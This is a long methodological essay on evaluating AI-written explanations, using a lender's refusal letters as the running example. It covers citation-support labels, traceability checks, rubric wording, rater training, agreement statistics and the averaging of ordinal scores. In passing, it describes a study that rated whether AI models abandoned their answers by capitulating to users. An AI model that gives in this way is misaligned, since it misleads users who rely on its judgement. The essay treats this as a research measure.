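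Many of the human errors were slips. Assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seem to have marked a sentence as supported because they already knew it was true. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence that said Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. A second reader could correct such mistakes, but two reviewers who disagree about whether a letter is satisfying may both be right.

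The next round used the same labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's assessors and a newer AI judge, GPT-OSS 120B, ranked the entries in a similar order. The assessors nearly always gave lower scores, though, and sometimes much lower ones. They gave one entry 0.49, while the AI judge gave it 0.80. This study also compares people with a model, so it does not show how far two assessors would agree.

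### When the source supports half the claim

Suppose a loan letter says, "Our policy limits total debt to 40 per cent of income and counts student loans towards the limit." It cites clause 4, which sets the 40 per cent limit but does not mention student loans. Two reviewers who both read the clause correctly may still disagree about the claim. One may pass it because they think the limit is the main point, while the other may fail it because the applicant was refused over a student loan.

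A "partial support" label lets the two reviewers agree, but someone still has to decide how to score it. Thakur and colleagues give full support 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. In a related competition for AI-written reports, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*) count partial support as no support, because the label does not show which part of the sentence lacks support. The claim also fails under Rashkin and colleagues' rule.

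The rules differ even more if the letter also cites clause 9, which counts student loans as debt but does not give the limit. Together, the two clauses support the whole claim.

| Scoring rule | Clause 4 only | Clauses 4 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues: the sources together must support everything | Fail | Pass |
| Thakur and colleagues: score the first source cited | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lawrie and colleagues: each source must support everything by itself | Fail | Fail |

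Reviewers could agree perfectly about what each clause says, and the properly sourced version of the claim would still score 1, 0.5 or 0.

The value assigned to partial support also affects the gap between two raters' overall scores. These are the average scores for the 6,742 TREC pairs that assessors labelled from scratch, with three possible values for partial support.

| Value of partial support | Assessors' average | GPT-4o's average | Gap |
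|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

The gap grows because GPT-4o often chose "partial support" where the assessors chose "no support". Merging these two categories raises the match rate from 56 to 74 per cent and kappa from 0.33 to 0.47. A strict yes-or-no question would therefore have produced more consistent labels here, but it would have treated partly supported claims the same as unsupported ones.

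The score also depends on whether it counts sentences without citations. Thakur and colleagues calculate a weighted precision, which averages over the citations, and a weighted recall, which averages over all the sentences. If only one of a letter's ten sentences has a citation, and that citation fully supports it, precision is 1 and recall is 0.1. Readers who see a "traceability score" without knowing which measure was used may not be able to tell whether the letter is well sourced or almost unsourced.

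Splitting the claim in two would avoid the "partial" label. Clause 4 supports the sentence about the limit but not the one about student loans, so reviewers would have two easy decisions. But splitting can hide errors that come from combining the statements. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because two supported statements can still mislead when they appear together, for example by putting events in the wrong order.

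### Checking a record and judging it

Some questions about process traceability have factual answers. For example, a lender can check whether its record of each refused loan application includes the model version, the application data and the time of the decision. An engineer can rerun the decision to see whether the model refuses the application again. Two engineers who do this properly should get the same result, so there is no agreement coefficient to calculate.

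The lender has to define "the same result" beforehand. A conventional scoring model should return the identical score, but a language model may word the letter differently each time. The lender might require only the same decision and the same main reason, but somebody would then have to judge whether two differently worded reasons are the same.

In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied checks of this kind to an AI agent that answers business questions from the database of a large online marketplace. They ran 50 questions three times on each of two models and recorded the agent's queries, results, errors and final answers. With the more capable model, the agent changed which tables it used or how it interpreted the question between runs on 41 of the 50 questions. The records showed what had changed, so the agent's process was traceable in that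 important respect even though its answers were not reproducible.

The records also revealed an error that someone reading only the answers could easily have missed. In one run, the agent's revenue figures were within about 0.3 per cent of the expected ones, although it had taken them from the wrong table. A script can detect this by comparing the table in the log with the required one, but a person must first decide which table is required. The checks therefore reduced the judgement needed for each output by having people make some decisions in advance. An expert in each business area drafted the expected answers and a second analyst approved them, but Kolli and colleagues did not calculate how far experts agreed.

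Missing records need separate treatment. Kolli and colleagues score each check as yes, partial, no or unknown, leave the unknowns out of the pass rate and report how many checks they could decide. Suppose the lender checks whether an approved version of its model made each of 100 refusals. In the logs, 48 refusals came from an approved version, two did not, and 50 have no version recorded. The pass rate is 48 out of 50, or 96 per cent. But a missing version is itself a failure of process traceability, so the lender would have to count the unknowns as fails or report beside the pass rate that only 50 per cent of the checks could be decided.

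Whether a log is sufficient is a judgement that depends on what the log is for. An engineer may be satisfied if it records the application data, the model version and every calculation. A complaints investigator may also need to know which credit agency supplied the debt figure and when. If the lender asks both to rate the log from 1 to 5, the engineer could reasonably give it a 5 and the investigator a 2. The lender would learn more by giving investigators the logs for 20 old refusals and counting how many they can reconstruct, including the origin of each figure.

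### The Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score

Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a rubric for AI-written work in investment banking, such as tables of bond terms and company profiles. Reviewers score seven criteria from 0 to 5. One of them, evidence traceability, corresponds to source traceability, and another, reviewability and auditability, is close to process traceability. The anchors are, in shortened form:

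| Score | Evidence traceability | Reviewability and auditability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sources | Nobody can reproduce the output |
| 1 | Most claims untraceable | Origin partly recoverable, with a lot of work |
| 2 | Sources given inconsistently | Origin recoverable for some claims |
| 3 | Most claims traceable, one or two hard to locate | Origin recoverable with effort |
| 4 | All substantive claims traceable to specific passages | Origin recoverable for all substantive claims |
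| 5 | As for 4, with quotation and paraphrase clearly distinguished | Full, machine-readable record that allows a rerun |

Much of this scale describes a count in words. A reviewer could list the claims, look for each one in its source and report that 18 out of 20 were there. Under the rubric, the reviewer instead gives a single score that also reflects which claims are "substantive" and how much effort the search took. If every claim is traceable but one takes ten minutes to find, a reviewer could give the output a 3 or a 4.

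The study used four AI judges to score 104 outputs, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers would agree. The average correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, depending on the criterion. Both traceability criteria were among the three with the lowest correlations, at 0.50 or below, so the judges were no more consistent on traceability than on the other qualities. They also differed in strictness, with one scoring about 0.7 points lower than another on average. Ahuja calls a study with human reviewers a priority and suggests supplementing the scale with yes-or-no checklists.

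The paper's worked example suggests that judges can confuse the two senses of traceability. An AI judge gave a table of bond terms 5 out of 5 for reviewability because the table had section references on every row, clear notes about missing information and a tidy layout. Those features help a reader check the table against the bond prospectus, which is source traceability. The anchor for a 5 requires a record that allows a rerun, but the judge could not know whether one existed because it saw only the task, the source document and the output.

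### What could be counted

Several parts of traceability could be counted, some of them only after somebody has set a rule.

| Question | How to answer it | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does each claim have a citation? | Count | What counts as one claim |
| Does the cited document exist, with the stated details? | Look it up | Which near matches to accept |
| Does the quote appear in the source? | Search the text | Almost nothing |
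| Does the source support the claim? | Ask raters, preferably yes or no for each claim | Vague wording, inference and missing context |
| Does the record give the data and model version? | Count | Which details to require |
| Does a rerun give the same result? | Run it | What counts as the same |
| Did the system use the required source? | Search the log | Which source to require |
| Is the record sufficient? | Ask raters, or test whether investigators can reconstruct decisions | What investigators may need to find out |

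*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checked details such as publication type and digital identifier in AI-written references, and settled 94.1 per cent of them by simple text matching. An AI judge handled the rest. A person relabelled 521 of those and disagreed with the judge on 102. Of these disagreements, 66 were about whether a related publication type is a partial match or whether a preprint's identifier matches that of the published paper. With a written rule for each question, raters would not need to decide it case by case.

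Narrow questions also seem to help raters agree when they still have to use judgement. In *AuthTrace* (2026), an annotator reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on single pieces of evidence, 1,000 for each of two measures, and agreed with 91.2 per cent on one measure and 88.4 per cent on the other. When a person and the AI judge scored whole answers from 0 to 3, most of their disagreements were over whether an answer with partial credit deserved a 1 or a 2. The tasks differed in more than the scale, so the comparison is only suggestive.

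If the lender counts what it can, it should report the results separately from its reviewers' verdicts on support. Suppose the 50 letters contain 200 citations, every cited clause exists and every quote is accurate, but only 120 of the clauses support the claims beside them. The letters would score 100 per cent for having citations, 100 per cent for citing real clauses, 100 per cent for quoting accurately and 60 per cent for support. The average would be 90 per cent, even though two in five of the cited clauses don't support the claims beside them.

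## Rubric wording, rater training and lasting disagreement

Rewriting the rubric or training the raters often increases agreement, so a lender whose reviewers disagree can try either. But reviewers can learn to agree on a poor standard. Some disagreements also remain after training because reviewers want different things from an explanation.

### The order of work

The lender would start by writing down who the letters are for and what they should achieve. One goal might be that an applicant with no financial training can name the main reason for the refusal after one reading. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, tell evaluators to settle an explanation's task, audience and goal before scoring it. The people who wrote explanations for the study would also have benefited from this advice. Some had researchers or students in mind, one wrote for a general audience,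 and one was frustrated that the intended readers were unclear.

The next step is to write anchors that specify what reviewers should look for. "Names the fact that counted most towards the refusal and gives its value" does this, while "Explains the reason well" leaves each reviewer to supply a standard. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, cite earlier research in which representative examples and added context tended to bring AI judges' scores closer to people's, while more complicated rubrics tended to move them further apart. They also found that negative wording can cause scoring errors. In one medical rubric, a reply meets a criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Two AI judges marked this criterion as met for a reply that contained only follow-up questions, even though one of them had just correctly explained that the reply failed.

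Reviewers then need practice letters that cover the whole scale. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, scored replies from chatbots that teachers had set up for their classes. For calibration, they chose 16 exchanges, one for each of the four score levels on each of four criteria. If the lender drew 16 letters at random and most were good, its reviewers might never discuss what a 1 looks like. The practice letters should also stay out of the final set. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a scheme for scoring research papers, has its coders practise on a paper they will not score later.

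A test can show whether reviewers are ready, if it is long enough. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI retrieval systems, required its 32 annotators to score at least 95 per cent on 100 items, and all of them did. Someone who gets 80 per cent of such questions right would almost never pass that test, but would score at least nine out of ten on a ten-question test 38 per cent of the time. The pass rule also matters. *Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026) sends student coders for more training only if both their kappa with a researcher's coding is below 0.4 and their agreement is below 80 per cent. A coder who never notices a kind of remark that makes up 5 per cent of the transcript would have a kappa of 0 but an agreement of 95 per cent, and so would not be sent for more training.

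The reviewers now score the practice set separately, compare their scores, discuss the differences and revise the rubric. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators scored AI replies, attended a workshop about their disagreements and then scored independently again. The researchers compared each annotator with a panel of three experts in both rounds. This comparison can reveal one struggling annotator whom a group-wide coefficient might hide.

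Once the lender has finalized the rubric, the reviewers score new letters without seeing one another's scores, and the lender calculates agreement from those scores.

### Why agreement has to come from new items

Suppose two of the lender's reviewers give the same score to 12 of 20 practice letters, then discuss the other eight and agree on a score for each. They now match on all 20, but they would have done so even if the discussion had taught them nothing. If they then score 50 new letters separately and match on 34, their agreement is 68 per cent. This figure, unlike the perfect match on the practice letters, helps the lender predict whether they will agree on the next letter.

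Papers differ in whether they report agreement from before or after raters settle their disagreements. In *Reflective Computing* (2026), a second coder scored a set of computing systems, settled disputes with the author and then scored the systems again from fuller sources. By then the coder had seen both sets of scores for the disputed cases, so the paper takes its reliability figures only from the first round. The discussion could not have influenced those figures, but the codebook still had four open questions when that round was scored. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports a kappa of 1.00 for 15 free-text fields, and warns that this reflects text the annotators had agreed on, not independent coding.

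Riahi and colleagues compared human ratings of 58 exchanges with an AI judge's and found a weighted kappa of 0.806 across the four criteria. They then rewrote the criteria and instructions that had caused disagreement and evaluated the same 58 exchanges again, and kappa rose to 0.883. The percentages imply 14 more exact matches out of 232 ratings. Of these, 11 were on whether the chatbot kept to its assigned persona, and kappa for that criterion rose from 0.604 to 0.832. Some of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to known cases, because the researchers had already seen which exchanges caused trouble. They had another 232 exchanges on which they could have tested the revisions.

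Some researchers prefer not to report agreement. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes two researchers who sorted students' prompts into categories and resolved their differences by discussion. It argues that a kappa between them would measure how vague a definition was at the time, rather than the quality of the definition they eventually adopted. Discussion is a reasonable way to build categories for a single dataset, but a lender that keeps adding reviewers needs to know how its definitions work for someone who missed the discussion.

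### Changes that went with higher agreement

One of the largest differences comes from an older study, *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sought ratings from 1 to 7 for the informativeness and clarity of 300 human-written explanations, such as why one sentence follows from another or why a post is hateful. They first used crowdworkers in the United States who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98 per cent, but Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings was only 0.139.

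They then turned to graduate students, showed them explanations of low, moderate and high quality, and tested them with ten questions about five explanations. Students needed nine correct answers to qualify, and alpha among the seven who did was 0.721.

The people, the training and the test all changed at once, so it is unclear from the study which mattered. The test excluded only one of eight candidates, so screening probably made little difference. The test may have helped more by teaching candidates the researchers' standard, since another candidate failed at first and passed after a second training session. Experienced crowdworkers had supplied the test answers and three experts had checked them, so the students who passed had already shown that they could reproduce a particular set of judgements.

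A study of online courses is closer to the lender's situation, because its explanations were about a model's predictions. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn technical output, such as which study habits had pushed a student towards a predicted fail, into written reports. Three experts spent an hour discussing the criteria and a few samples, then answered yes-or-no questions about the same reports, such as whether the text used the model's prediction correctly. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.71 but was 0.52 on whether the report used the content and structure of the course. The number of shared reports is 42 in the main text and 48 in the appendix. The design of two students, three explanation methods and eight styles of prompt would give 48.

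Swamy and colleagues credit the workshop for the high agreement. However, no experts scored the reports without a workshop or used a graded scale, so the study can't show how much the training or the yes-or-no format contributed. The experts could also answer several of the questions by checking the report against the data supplied with it, which may have made agreement easier. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), reports that expert educators disagreed on a harder question, which explanations were trustworthy. It also reports that five explanation methods gave systematically different explanations for the same students and the same model. A report could therefore earn a "yes" for following its method's output exactly even if the method was wrong about the model.

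A new scoring rule can raise agreement by changing what is being scored. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), three annotators judged, among other things, whether an AI model that changed its answer had a principled basis or was just giving in. In a pilot, agreement on this question fell below the target of 0.7. The researchers then required a word-for-word quotation for every "principled" verdict, told annotators to choose "capitulation" if the basis was unclear, and added a category for borderline cases. Agreement, measured by kappa, reached 0.74 for one model's replies and 0.72 for another's.

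Annotators who are unsure about the same reply agree because the rule specifies what to choose. The rule also moves unclear cases out of the "principled" category, so the reported share of principled answers is probably too low. The paper calls that share an upper bound, but it seems to be a lower bound. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* has a similar rule for settling disagreements, under which raters give the lower score unless the evidence is explicit. If the lender adopted such a rule, its scores might become more consistent but would also fall, even if the letters stayed the same.

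### Rubrik's nested questions

*Rubrik's Cube* presents a rubric, called Rubrik, that replaces a grade with a series of yes-or-no questions. An explanation that states a decision and a reason is at least a "commentary". The evaluator then checks its grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. If it fails any of these checks, it is a bad commentary and the scoring stops. If it passes them all and gives evidence, it is a "justification", which is good if the evidence is plausible. A good justification that contains emotional language, or qualifiers such as "presumably", is an "argument", which is good if the writer's stance is clear.

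Suppose a loan letter says that the lender refused the application because of existing debt, cites £9,000 on three credit cards, and then restates the refusal in different words. The rubric's questions are simple, but conciseness is tested before evidence, so the repetition makes the letter a bad commentary however good its evidence is. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also left out fidelity, because it concerns the inner workings of AI models and they wanted a rubric for explanations of every kind. An explanation can therefore be rated a good justification even if it misrepresents how the model reached its decision.

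Two expert evaluators applied Rubrik to 920 explanations. Their agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on its individual components and qualities. Both figures come from a custom measure that gives partial credit for near misses. If one evaluator chooses "commentary" and the other "justification", they score 67 per cent, because a commentary has two of a justification's three components. "Commentary" against "argument" scores 50 per cent. Unlike kappa, the measure makes no allowance for chance agreement. One AI model labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications and still scored 0.831 against the human evaluators.

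The evaluators' totals allow a rough comparison with kappa.

| | None | Commentary | Justification | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0 | 293 | 406 | 221 |
| Evaluator 2 | 5 | 264 | 229 | 422 |

With these totals, the evaluators could have chosen the same type for at most 714 explanations (77.6 per cent). Chance agreement is 31.1 per cent, so Cohen's kappa cannot be higher than (0.776 − 0.311) / (1 − 0.311), or about 0.67.

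The same correction works for the custom measure. "Justification" against "argument" would presumably score 75 per cent, since they share three of four components. Two evaluators who assigned the totals above at random would then score about 0.75. The observed 0.86 is only about 43 per cent of the way from 0.75 to perfect agreement, which is a moderate result for a new rubric.

### Whether more agreement means better scores

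The lender could get almost perfect agreement by asking raters whether each letter has more than 100 words, but this clearly wouldn't measure explanation quality. Rewriting a rubric can also move it away from its purpose in less obvious ways.

Han and Kim tested this with five AI judges. They split existing rubrics into smaller criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, then rewrote those criteria without seeing any human ratings. The judges scored new items with the original and rewritten rubrics, and Han and Kim compared the judges' scores with one another and with people's scores.

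| What the judges scored | Change in alpha between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Replies in general conversation | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Brackets show 95 per cent intervals, and the measure of agreement with people differs between rows. Only the first gain in alpha met Han and Kim's preset standard of an increase of at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero. The fall in agreement with people on medical conversations was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

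On the news summaries, rewriting the same number of other criteria, chosen at random, left alpha roughly unchanged. The judges' disagreement was therefore a useful guide to which wording was unclear. But rewriting the criteria they disagreed on made the judges agree more with one another without detectably increasing their agreement with experts.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the model that rewrote the rubric could not know which meaning the human raters had in mind. In the loan rubric, "the main reason" could mean the fact that counted most towards the refusal or the fact that the applicant could most easily change. Specifying the second meaning would make reviewers agree more, but they would be rating the wrong thing if the lender meant the first. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous wording, and a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide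 what it should mean. The lender could use the written statement of purpose to decide this.

The experiment is not evidence that clearer rubrics are useless. Han and Kim tested only whether they could detect a change in agreement with people, not whether agreement stayed the same. The rewriting covered only five of the 34 medical criteria, which applied to 15 per cent of the items. All five judges were AI models, and none scored explanations. Three came from the same developer, and one of those three also did the rewriting. Human reviewers who help to revise a rubric may also know what its author meant.

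### Whether the rubric produced the score

Completed rubrics can give a false picture of how reviewers reached their scores. A tutor might decide from a general impression that an essay deserves 28 out of 40, then choose marks for each criterion that add up to 28.

In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) studied 400 grading traces, records of how 10 expert tutors marked 100 stories by secondary-school students. Each trace contains marks for ten criteria, written comments and highlighted passages that the tutor linked to a criterion. The researchers calculated a score from these parts, then recalculated it with some of them removed. Removing the criterion for description, theme or characters lowered the score by about 25 per cent on average, while removing the one for opening, ending or plot lowered it by less than 1 per cent. Removing highlighted passages made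 little difference. They conclude that the rubric is central to interpreting the scores and that tutors may have added the passages afterwards as justifications.

Much of this result follows from the arithmetic. The calculation starts from the tutors' marks for each criterion, so removing a criterion also removes its marks. For the passages, it divides the criterion's mark by the maximum and averages the result over the highlighted passages. If the mark is 3 out of 4, the average is 0.75 whether there are three passages or two, and it changes only when the last one is removed. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not identify what caused the marks. The tutors may have used the rubric to reach a score or filled it in to match one they had already chosen, and the traces would look the same.

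As an experiment, the lender could copy a letter, remove the fact that one criterion asks about, and give the two versions to different reviewers. If the reviewers use the rubric as written, the score for that criterion should fall and the others should stay about the same. If every score falls, the halo effect is a likely explanation.

The traces are better evidence that tutors differ. In an analysis of variance, differences between essays accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation in marks and differences between tutors for 6.8 per cent. One group of tutors highlighted an average of 1.68 passages per essay for accuracy. The other group highlighted 0.68 and spread its attention more evenly over narrative qualities such as description and theme.

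### Errors and differences of view

One of the lender's reviewers might mistakenly give a letter a 2 for completeness because they missed the sentence about debt, then raise the score when a colleague points it out. If two reviewers understand "the main reason" differently, defining the phrase should resolve the disagreement. But one reviewer may think every refusal letter must say how to appeal, while another thinks this information belongs on the website. Both may have read the letter and the rubric correctly, so more practice is unlikely to make them agree.

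Disagreement of this last type seems to have been common in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot replies about mental health. Three psychiatrists scored 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, and the replies were advice and support, not explanations. The psychiatrists had detailed anchors and a 90-minute session beforehand in which they scored practice replies and discussed their differences. Even so, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores, ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

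Agreement was worst on whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits, with an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this criterion. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In later interviews, the first psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to say it was an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy.

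A steady gap in strictness can make alpha negative even when raters don't put the items in opposite orders. If one reviewer gave ten letters a 4 each and another gave them all a 2, interval alpha would be −0.9. Different standards would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by occasional slips.

The evidence for the other criteria is weaker. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study cannot show how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The interviews came after the scoring, and people can invent good reasons for scores they gave on impulse. The psychiatrists also seem to have had trouble separating some criteria, since their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews support this for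 the criterion about the chatbot's limits, but some of the disagreement on other criteria could still be measurement error.

### Keeping disagreement or setting one standard

Jafari and colleagues argue that researchers should keep such disagreement in their data. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view of the reply. Longer discussion might produce agreement, but that agreement could be conformity. Seeking agreement also makes sense only if there is a correct answer to find, and one of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues would have experts state their approach before rating, store each score with that approach, and send the most disputed replies for closer human review. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies concerning attention-deficit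 disorder, so averaging could hide disagreement where mistakes are most dangerous.

Qualification tests can conceal them too. The strict psychiatrist would probably have failed a test based on the lenient psychiatrist's scores.

One argument for a single standard is that the lender must make a single decision, to release its assistant or hold it back, even if its reviewers have different philosophies. Applicants also have a claim to consistent treatment, which they don't get if the same letter's acceptability depends on which reviewer is working that day. Averaging the reviewers' ratings also sets a standard, but one that nobody chose and that changes whenever the panel does.

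The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the lender can keep every reviewer's scores and reasons and still decide by one rule. Suppose 30 of its 50 letters say how to appeal. Reviewers should easily agree on which 20 don't, though they may never agree on how to rate those letters for completeness from 1 to 5. Whoever is responsible for the letters has to set a policy on whether they must include this information, considering the law and applicants' needs. If the policy requires it, the 20 letters fail on that point, and the lender keeps the scores of reviewers who disagreed in case the policy changes.

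This does not work for every dispute. Reviewers could check for an appeal notice or a statement that a chatbot is an AI, but the psychiatrists also disagreed about empathy, which reviewers cannot check by looking for a particular sentence. If the lender wants its letters to be considerate, it may have to choose whose judgement counts, perhaps that of the applicants who receive them, and say that it made this choice.

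## Whether the scores can be averaged

The third premise is that it makes sense to average the scores. The lender's average of 4.1 combines three reviewers' scores for 50 letters. If the rubric had several criteria, the average would combine those too.

### Order and distance

Averaging scores requires an interval scale, on which equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the property being measured, as with degrees Celsius. The anchors in the loan rubric may establish only an ordinal scale, on which numbers give just an order, like finishing places in a race.

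If the grades are only ordinal, any numbers that increase from the worst grade to the best are as valid as 1 to 5.

| | Grades | Mean with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean with labels 1, 2, 2.5, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Second assistant | 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Changing the middle grade's label by half a point reverses the ranking of the assistants. The new labels would be better than the old ones if a letter graded 3 were only slightly better than a letter graded 2, perhaps because the anchor for a 3 requires correct grammar but no more information than the anchor for a 2.

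Relabelling can also change a pass into a fail. Suppose 45 per cent of the lender's scores were 3s and 55 per cent were 5s, for an average of 4.1, and the cut-off is at grade 4. If that grade is really worth 4.2, the cut-off rises to 4.2 but the average stays at 4.1, because none of the scores is a 4, and the assistant fails. If all the scores were 4s and 5s, no relabelling could have this effect.

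*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) gives a test for whether relabelling can reverse a comparison. For two assistants, the test compares the share of each one's letters at or below each grade. If one assistant never has the larger share, no relabelling can give it the lower average. In the example, the second assistant has more letters at or below grade 2 but fewer at or below grade 3, so which assistant has the higher average depends on the labels.

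Kaiser and Lepinteur also measure how far a set of labels departs from equal steps, from 0 for equal steps to 1 for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. British and American adults used sliders to show how they had understood the gaps on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, and the average departure was about 0.17. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, a departure of only 0.09 is enough to tie the two assistants, and a larger one in the same direction reverses their order.

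Averages are safer to compare when the differences between them are large. Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed published economics research on wellbeing and found that a plausible relabelling could reverse about 25 per cent of the results, and that some order-preserving relabelling could reverse about 60 per cent. But roughly 95 per cent of the results originally significant at the 0.1 per cent level stayed significant at the 5 per cent level under any relabelling. The people in these surveys were rating their own lives, so the figures are only a rough guide to ratings by reviewers who work from written anchors.

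### The argument over means

Researchers have argued for decades about whether to average ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which are rating scales with a few ordered answers. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated it as interval data, with equal distances between answers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or put two groups in the wrong order.

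Unequal spread is one cause, as a figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* illustrates. Suppose reviewers judge each letter's quality exactly, then round it to the nearest grade from 1 to 5. The quality of each assistant's letters follows a bell curve, with an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first assistant, and an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for the second. The first gets an average score of 4.38 and the second gets 3.97. The second assistant's letters are slightly better on average but miss the cut-off, because scores are capped at 5 and its best letters can't fully make up for its bad ones.

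The lender may well prefer the first assistant, because an applicant who receives an incomprehensible letter gains nothing from an excellent one sent to someone else. The lower score is a mistake only if the lender wanted to know the average underlying quality.

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) use economists' theory of preferences to criticise averaging ratings of AI-written text. They argue that equal steps between scores are not enough to justify averaging, because rounding can reverse a preference. For example, if a rater always rounds up, texts worth 3.0 each get an average score of 3. An even mix of texts worth 2.1 and 3.1 gets an average score of 3.5, although its average worth is only 2.6.

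Different raters' scores may not be comparable either. One reviewer may reserve a 5 for the best letter a bank could write, while another gives it to any letter without a mistake. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that raters need to agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same values. Reference translations can help in machine translation, but open-ended writing has too many good answers. The lender's letters are probably in between, so a model letter for each refusal would help.

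Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested average ratings on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model. Ninety crowdworkers rated stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected five results: each model would beat the next smaller one, people would beat the smallest model, and people would tie with the largest. The estimated chances matched all five, but the average ratings matched only two.

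This is weaker evidence against averaging than it sounds. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the three gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. The largest model's stories also had a higher average rating than those written by people, which is an error only if the two should have tied. A tie was expected because readers in one study could not tell the two apart, but readers who can't identify the author may still prefer one set of stories. The alternative method also cannot show the lender whether either system is good enough, because it only compares them.

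The main defence of means is practical. Norman (2010) argues in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* that tests on means give nearly correct answers even when their assumptions fail. In an earlier study that Norman cites, researchers tried data with differently shaped distributions, and 17 of 20 tests gave a probability between 0.04 and 0.07 where the correct value was 0.05. Norman also reports the argument that single ratings may be ordinal but sums of many ratings are interval. Liddell and Kruschke dispute this. They found that averaging several ordinal measurements did not reduce the errors.

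Norman's evidence is mostly about how often a test gives a false alarm. It supports using means to compare two assistants whose scores have a similar spread, especially if the gap is large. It does not show that letters averaging 4.1 are better than those described by the anchor for a 4, and a fixed cut-off depends on that.

Readers can sometimes work out whether uneven spacing between grades affects a result. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, had specialists in life cycle assessment, the study of products' environmental effects, rate how well AI models explained their answers. The grades were "poor", "average", "good" and "expert / better than human", numbered 1 to 4, and there is little reason to think they are evenly spaced. Only one model had a mean score above 3, at 3.17. Its published figures fit 12 ratings: four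 4s, six 3s and two 2s. Its mean would therefore stay above "good" unless the step from "average" to "good" were at least twice the step from "good" to "expert". Twelve ratings are few, but uneven spacing is not a strong objection to this result.

### Alternatives to the mean

Suppose three reviewers give one letter 3, 3 and 3, and another letter 1, 3 and 5. Both letters average 3. The reviewers agree that the first is middling, but they disagree about the second so widely that somebody should find out why. If each set of scores instead covers three letters from one assistant, the first assistant is consistently middling, and the second gives one applicant in three a useless explanation.

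The median, or middle score, is also 3 in both cases. Its advantage is that relabelling cannot change which of two systems has the higher median, as Kaiser and Lepinteur note. But it ignores how far the other scores are from the middle. If 26 of the lender's 50 letters score 4 and the other 24 score 1, the median is 4, and the assistant passes even though almost half its letters got the lowest score.

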